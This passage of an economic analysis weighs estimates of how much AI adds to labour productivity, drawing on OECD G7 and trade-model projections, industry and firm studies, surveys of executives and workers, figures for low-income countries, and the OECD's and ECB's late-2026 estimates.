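Imas became more confident in March 2026, when revised data showed stronger growth. He cites Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He also cites Jason Furman, a former sceptic who now thinks AI may be contributing. Part of the change came from a revision that cut payroll growth by about 403,000 jobs while GDP growth stayed strong. Those jobs are roughly 0.25% of US payroll employment, so one revision to the job count can change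 measured productivity by more than half of AI's annual contribution in the OECD group's low scenario.

Growth has since slowed. Nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), so the average for the previous three quarters was only about 1.6%. Swings this large easily hide a contribution of half a percentage point, and national figures can't show why output per hour rose.

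### Looking for AI in particular industries

If AI explains the acceleration in productivity, the industries most suited to AI should have sped up most. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested this in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He tried six measures of exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries' productivity accelerated through 2024.

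Luck attributes the productivity gains to firms keeping more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and then letting their workforces shrink, which raises output per hour only once. Industries that had held on to the most workers saw the sharpest slowdown in hours after 2022. This is good evidence about hours, but it doesn't establish that the productivity gains will disappear. CSIS also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of TFP that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. It rose by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity rose by about 2.5%. One year of this estimate is weak evidence, but it fits Luck's account better than it fits an AI boom.

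The industry test casts doubt on the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration up to 2024, but not on the OECD projections. If 10% of firms used AI in 2024, the middle of the range in official surveys, the OECD formula gives a gain of 30% × 50% × 10% = 1.5% in a service with 50% exposure and 0.3% in a manual sector with 10% exposure. A gap of 1.2 percentage points, built up over about two years, would be hard to detect among the usual fluctuations in industry productivity.

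Syverson ran a similar test with data through 2025, using the share of firms that had adopted AI instead of exposure scores. Sectors with more adoption tended to increase their contribution to productivity growth, but the correlation was weak enough to be chance. It more than doubles without retail, which sped up a lot while using little AI, though Syverson admits that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit the pattern is risky. His comparison also starts in 2019, so it includes the pandemic and three years before ChatGPT.

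Evidence from individual firms is more favourable. An August 2026 paper by Tania Babina and colleagues, as summarised by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, covers 2018 to 2024. Firms whose share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more had 7.5 percentage points more TFP growth over the six years. Babina's earlier study, which ended in 2018, found no link between AI investment and productivity, as Imas notes. The newer result is encouraging, but well-run firms may both hire AI specialists and grow faster for other reasons. A firm can also raise its sales per worker by taking customers from competitors, which does little for its industry as a whole.

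Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) go further, concluding that AI already materially affects official productivity figures. They find that software and software research contributed half of the 2% average annual growth in US labour productivity between 2017 and 2024. They also attribute half of the 1.2-point increase over the 2012–2017 growth rate to software. But most software is not AI, and most of the 2017–2024 period came before ChatGPT, so the 0.6 points of extra growth is better read as an upper limit on AI's contribution in those years.

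Surveys of executives give numbers closer to the OECD group's. Imas describes a survey of nearly 750 finance chiefs in which Salomé Baslandze and colleagues found that AI raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. If that two-to-one ratio lasts, gains will be much more even across sectors than the OECD group's exposure scores imply, and the Baumol effect will be weaker. In a larger survey of firms in four countries by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected a 1.4% productivity gain over the next three years, or a little under half a point a year.

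Official statistics may also miss some of the gains. When a firm pays staff to reorganise its work around AI, statisticians count the cost but don't treat the more efficient organisation as an investment, so measured productivity is too low at first. It is too high later, when the reorganisation raises output. Syverson calls this pattern a productivity J-curve, and his research with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock suggests that the early understatement can last more than ten years. If AI follows this pattern, official figures could fall short of the OECD group's projection even if the group is right about the gains by 2034.

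## Estimates for other countries, and the part played by adoption and trade

The United States is close to the best case in the OECD group's estimates because it has large financial and professional-services industries and many firms that adopted AI early. In their June 2025 paper on the G7, Filippucci and colleagues applied the three-part formula to each of the seven economies and found that the gains in several would be up to 50% smaller than in the United States.

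The OECD kept the 30% gain per task and calculated each country's exposure from its mix of industries. Adoption was harder to estimate because no survey measures it the same way everywhere.

### Counting the firms that use AI

According to Filippucci and colleagues, national statistics offices' surveys of AI use differ in the periods, industries and sizes of firm they cover, in how they define a firm, and in their questions about what firms use AI for. A country whose survey leaves out very small businesses will usually report higher adoption than one whose survey includes them, even if firms in both countries behave identically.

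The economists adjusted the surveys from Canada, the United States and the EU countries so that they all measure roughly the same thing, regular use of AI in core business functions. Data for the United Kingdom and Japan were missing or not comparable, so the economists estimated how adoption varies with digital infrastructure, skills and industry mix, then used those characteristics to predict British and Japanese adoption.

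The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom have the highest current adoption rates. The American rate was probably about 7% when the projections began. This figure comes from subtracting the 23% rise that Chaar and colleagues describe for the slowest American path from the 30% that the G7 paper gives for the same path in 2034. The estimate is rough, because the same subtraction for the fastest path gives a starting rate of almost zero.

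The economists project adoption to 2034 by assuming that it follows an S-shaped path: it starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as fewer firms are left to adopt AI. They use three versions of this path, each based on an earlier technology. Depending on the version, adoption by 2034 reaches between 30% and about 60% in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany, and between 15% and 50% in France, Italy and Japan.

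| Scenario | Adoption modelled on | AI abilities | Labour productivity gain across the G7, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | electricity | baseline | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Medium | computers and the internet | expanded capabilities | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fast | mobile phones | expanded capabilities | 0.8 to 1.3 |

The step from slow to medium is larger than the step from medium to fast because it raises exposure as well as adoption.

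Across all three scenarios, the gain is 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan.

These would be large changes. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) quotes an OECD report that puts average labour productivity growth in the G7 at 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023. In the medium scenario, AI would add roughly another 0.6 percentage points a year even in the countries that gain least.

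### Why Italy and Japan gain less

The G7 paper attributes the differences between countries to AI adoption and to the size of the five most exposed sectors, which are IT services, telecommunications, publishing and media, finance, and professional services. These sectors make up about 25% of the economy in the US and 23% in Britain, but only around 15% in Japan, Italy and Germany.

A rough calculation suggests that the size of the five sectors explains little of the gap between countries. Average baseline exposure in the United States is about 35%. If the five sectors, which make up 25% of the economy, have 50% exposure, the rest must average 30%. Cutting the five sectors' share to 15% would then lower average exposure only to 33%, which would reduce the productivity gain by about 6%. But in the slow scenario, the gain in Italy and Japan is half that in the United States. Halving adoption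 from 30 to 15% would produce a gap of that size by itself.

This calculation is crude, because the remaining 75 to 85% of the economy also differs between countries. Filippucci and colleagues did a more careful version in their 2026 trade paper, separating the effect of adoption from that of the mix of industries. They too found that adoption explains more of the differences between countries. This is fairly good news for the countries at the bottom, since a government can do more about digital skills than about the size of its banking industry.

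It also means that the ranking depends on the least certain of the three inputs. Small differences in current adoption become large ones on an S-shaped path. If adoption in one country rises from 7 to 30% over ten years along a logistic curve, the standard formula for this shape, a second country that starts at 3.5% and follows the same curve reaches only 17%. The gap between them grows from 3.5 to 13 percentage points. An error of 3.5 points in measuring a country's starting level would grow in the same way.

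The comparison between the United States and Italy is more reliable because official surveys cover both countries. The United Kingdom's place near the top and Japan's near the bottom rest on imputed adoption rates. The imputation uses the mix of industries as a predictor, so that mix affects these two countries' estimates twice. Britain's large financial sector raises both its exposure and its predicted adoption, while Japan's small one lowers both. If Japanese firms use AI more than their country's characteristics suggest, Japan could move well up the ranking.

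Surveys of workers support the view that the United States is ahead of Europe. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 paper by Alexander Bick and colleagues summarised by Conversable Economist, found that a higher share of workers use generative AI in the United States than in Europe, and that American users spend more of their working time with it. Companies with better personnel management tend to use AI more, and the United States has more of these companies. The G7 paper does not list management quality among its predictors, so the imputed rates could be wrong for a country whose firms are unusually well or badly run.

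### How trade spreads the gains

The G7 paper assumes each country's gain depends only on what happens at home. For the trade paper, the OECD economists worked with Muhammed Yildirim of Harvard's Growth Lab and allowed for gains or losses from AI used abroad.

The estimates for other countries start with the same formula, but multiply by the increase in adoption over the decade rather than its final level, since firms that already use AI have made some of their gains before the period starts. Each sector's TFP gain then goes into a model of 76 economies and the rest of the world, in which every sector buys from others at home and abroad. As in the model for the United States, prices adjust until each sector sells all it produces.

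The main result is growth in real income per person, which measures how much people can buy with what their country earns. Real income can grow faster or slower than labour productivity if the country's terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports) change. The model assumes that AI doesn't change the share of people in work.

If AI makes foreign suppliers more productive and import prices fall by 3%, a country that spends 30% of its income on imports can buy about 0.9% more, even if none of its own firms use AI. But if it exports as much as it imports, and sells the same kinds of services as its suppliers, its export prices also fall by 3% and the gain disappears. It keeps the gain if it instead exports something AI has not made cheaper, such as copper.

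In the central scenario, where adoption follows the path of computers and the internet, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per person across the OECD and G20 countries. The United States is near the top, along with countries that have large knowledge-intensive service industries, such as Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Israel, Korea, Ireland and Sweden also have large gains, because conditions for adoption look good there. The range for labour productivity is almost the same, at 0.1 to 1 point, so trade does little to narrow the gap between the countries that gain most and least.

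On average, the gains are about 50% larger on the fast path and about 40% smaller on the slow path. Adoption is 60% on the fast path and 23% on the slow path, instead of 40%. The gains are therefore nearly proportional to the assumed adoption rate, even in a model with 76 economies.

Cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain in the OECD's Latin American and Central and Eastern European members. To test whether a country could benefit by leaving adoption to others, the economists calculated how each country would fare if it alone didn't adopt AI. It would still pay less for imports, but its exporters would lose business to cheaper foreign competitors, and in many cases its people would end up little better off. Countries that sell knowledge-intensive services would suffer most from this competition.

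A country that is slow to adopt AI might also catch up by learning from its suppliers. A Mexican manufacturer that buys American software with built-in AI may start using AI elsewhere in its business. In separate simulations, the economists found that strong learning effects could triple the productivity gain in some Latin American members and raise it by 30 to 40% in several Central and Eastern European ones. The effect is generally small elsewhere. These simulations assume much stronger learning than earlier research on the spread of innovations has found, so the tripling is better read as an upper limit than a forecast.

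The model uses trade patterns from 2019 and leaves out new trade barriers, which would reduce the gains from imports. It also leaves out two ways AI could change trade. Better translation could make it easier to sell abroad, and automated customer service could lead companies to bring call-centre work back home.

For countries without their own AI developers, a more serious omission is the price of AI. If a Chilean bank subscribes to an American AI system, part of its gain goes to the American developer, and the model doesn't count that payment. The economists argue that competition between developers should keep prices low over the next ten years. This is plausible given how fast prices have fallen, but the estimates for importing countries depend more on this assumption than the American estimate does.

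### Low-income and lower-middle-income countries

About 45% of the world's people live in low-income countries, where GDP per person is about a fiftieth of the rich-country level, or in lower-middle-income countries, where it is about a twentieth. Chaar and colleagues examined the three parts of the formula for these countries.

They found no clear evidence that AI helps less with a given task in a poor country. But exposure to AI is lower there, because more people work in farming, manufacturing and basic services. Adoption faces the most obstacles, since many people lack electricity, internet access or basic literacy, and AI services cost a lot relative to local incomes.

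The International Monetary Fund has estimated that AI might contribute about half as much to productivity growth in low-income countries as in advanced economies. Chaar and colleagues give good reasons to think this is too high. The IMF assumes that future adoption will follow its index of how well prepared each country is for AI, which averages about 30 indicators in four groups. An average is a poor guide to adoption when firms need several things at once. For example, sensible regulation raises a country's score even if power cuts prevent its firms from using AI.

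Figures on actual use also suggest a wider gap. The share of people who use ChatGPT is about a tenth as large in low-income countries as in high-income ones. It is rising quickly in many middle-income countries but remains close to zero in the poorest. These figures are an imperfect guide to business adoption because they include students and people using ChatGPT at home, but firms are unlikely to build AI into their core functions where hardly anyone has tried it.

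Poorer countries have some advantages, including younger workforces and, in a few cases, service exporters that already use AI heavily. Some people hope that these countries will skip a stage of development, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without building landline networks. Chaar and colleagues found that this has happened with communications but not with advanced automation in production. Using a chatbot on a phone resembles adopting a communications technology, but the OECD formula counts AI in core business functions, which is closer to automating production.

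Chaar and colleagues also mention gains as low as 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points a year. These figures come from an early version of the work on OECD and G20 economies, and apply to the economies in that group with the weakest conditions for adoption. In the poorest countries, the gain over ten years would probably be even smaller. The economists expect AI to contribute significantly to growth outside the leading economies only over a longer period.

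### The estimates of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the OECD published a new edition of its *Economic Outlook*, its main forecast for the world economy. In it, the OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if people and firms use it more widely and intensively, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's chief economist, said at the launch that the range applies over a decade, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ocse*.

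The new range looks almost identical to the OECD group's 2024 estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points, but that estimate was for TFP growth in the United States. Neither news report specifies which measure of productivity or which countries the new range covers. If it refers to TFP, it equals about 0.3 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. If it refers to labour productivity, its upper end is less than half the 1.3 points in the G7 paper's fast scenario. An average for all OECD members should also be lower than a figure for the United States. The new range therefore neither confirms nor lowers the 2024 estimate.

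Scarpetta said that more than 65% of people in OECD countries use AI in everyday life. Xinhua reports that less than 10% use it intensively every day at work, and that most firms that have adopted AI haven't yet reorganised their business around it. This supports the OECD group's decision to count only regular use in core functions. A forecast based on how many people have tried AI would have put most rich countries near the end of the S-shaped path, even though they are still near the beginning in serious use.

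Scarpetta named three obstacles to wider use: people distrust the technology, firms lack skills and infrastructure, and many are unsure that the benefits will justify the cost or the possible job losses. Of these, only skills and infrastructure are among the G7 paper's predictors of adoption. If distrust varies a lot between countries, the projected rates could be wrong even where current adoption is well measured.

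The *Economic Outlook* also says that the boom in AI investment is supporting growth now. This effect is separate from the 0.2 to 0.6 points, because a new data centre adds to GDP as soon as a company builds it, even if its customers never become more productive. One also can't simply add the productivity estimates to an ordinary growth forecast, because such forecasts usually already assume some continued technological progress, as Filippucci and colleagues warn in the trade paper.

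European Central Bank staff expect AI to add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to euro area productivity growth over the next decade if firms adopt it broadly, and about half as much if adoption is slower, according to EconoTimes' *ECB's Vujčić says AI could lift euro area productivity growth* (2026). Boris Vujčić, the bank's vice-president, gave the estimate in a speech (ECB, 2026).

The ECB's slower case, 0.15 to 0.2 points, is close to the 0.2 that the OECD group projects for Italy if adoption is slow. The two institutions differ much more about fast adoption, which the OECD group projects would add 0.8 points in Italy. EconoTimes doesn't specify the ECB's measure of productivity either, but even if the fast-adoption figure is for TFP, it is equivalent to 0.45 to 0.6 points of labour productivity growth, which is still well below 0.8.

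Other estimates for Europe are closer to the ECB's. Chaar and colleagues cite two early studies that put the gain in labour productivity at about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year, and Haskel's central estimate for Europe is about 0.3. One of the two early studies was a paper for an ECB conference, which makes the agreement weaker evidence, but it still suggests that the OECD group's fast scenario is optimistic for Europe.

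Vujčić also pointed to Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The United States has about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing capacity, China about 15%, and Europe less than 5%. In its estimates for European countries, the OECD group assumes that firms there can keep using the best models, wherever those models run.

Vujčić said that the proportion of people in the euro area who use AI at work has doubled since 2024, to over 50%, and that the typical user reports saving about three hours a week. If these reports are right, AI should already have had a much larger effect. Three hours is about 8% of a 38-hour week, so across half the workforce the saving would be 4% of all working time. That is as much as the ECB's staff expect AI to add in ten years of broad adoption. Some workers probably overestimate how much time they save, as the developers in METR's trial did. Others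 may save the time, but their employers get no extra output until they give them other work to do.
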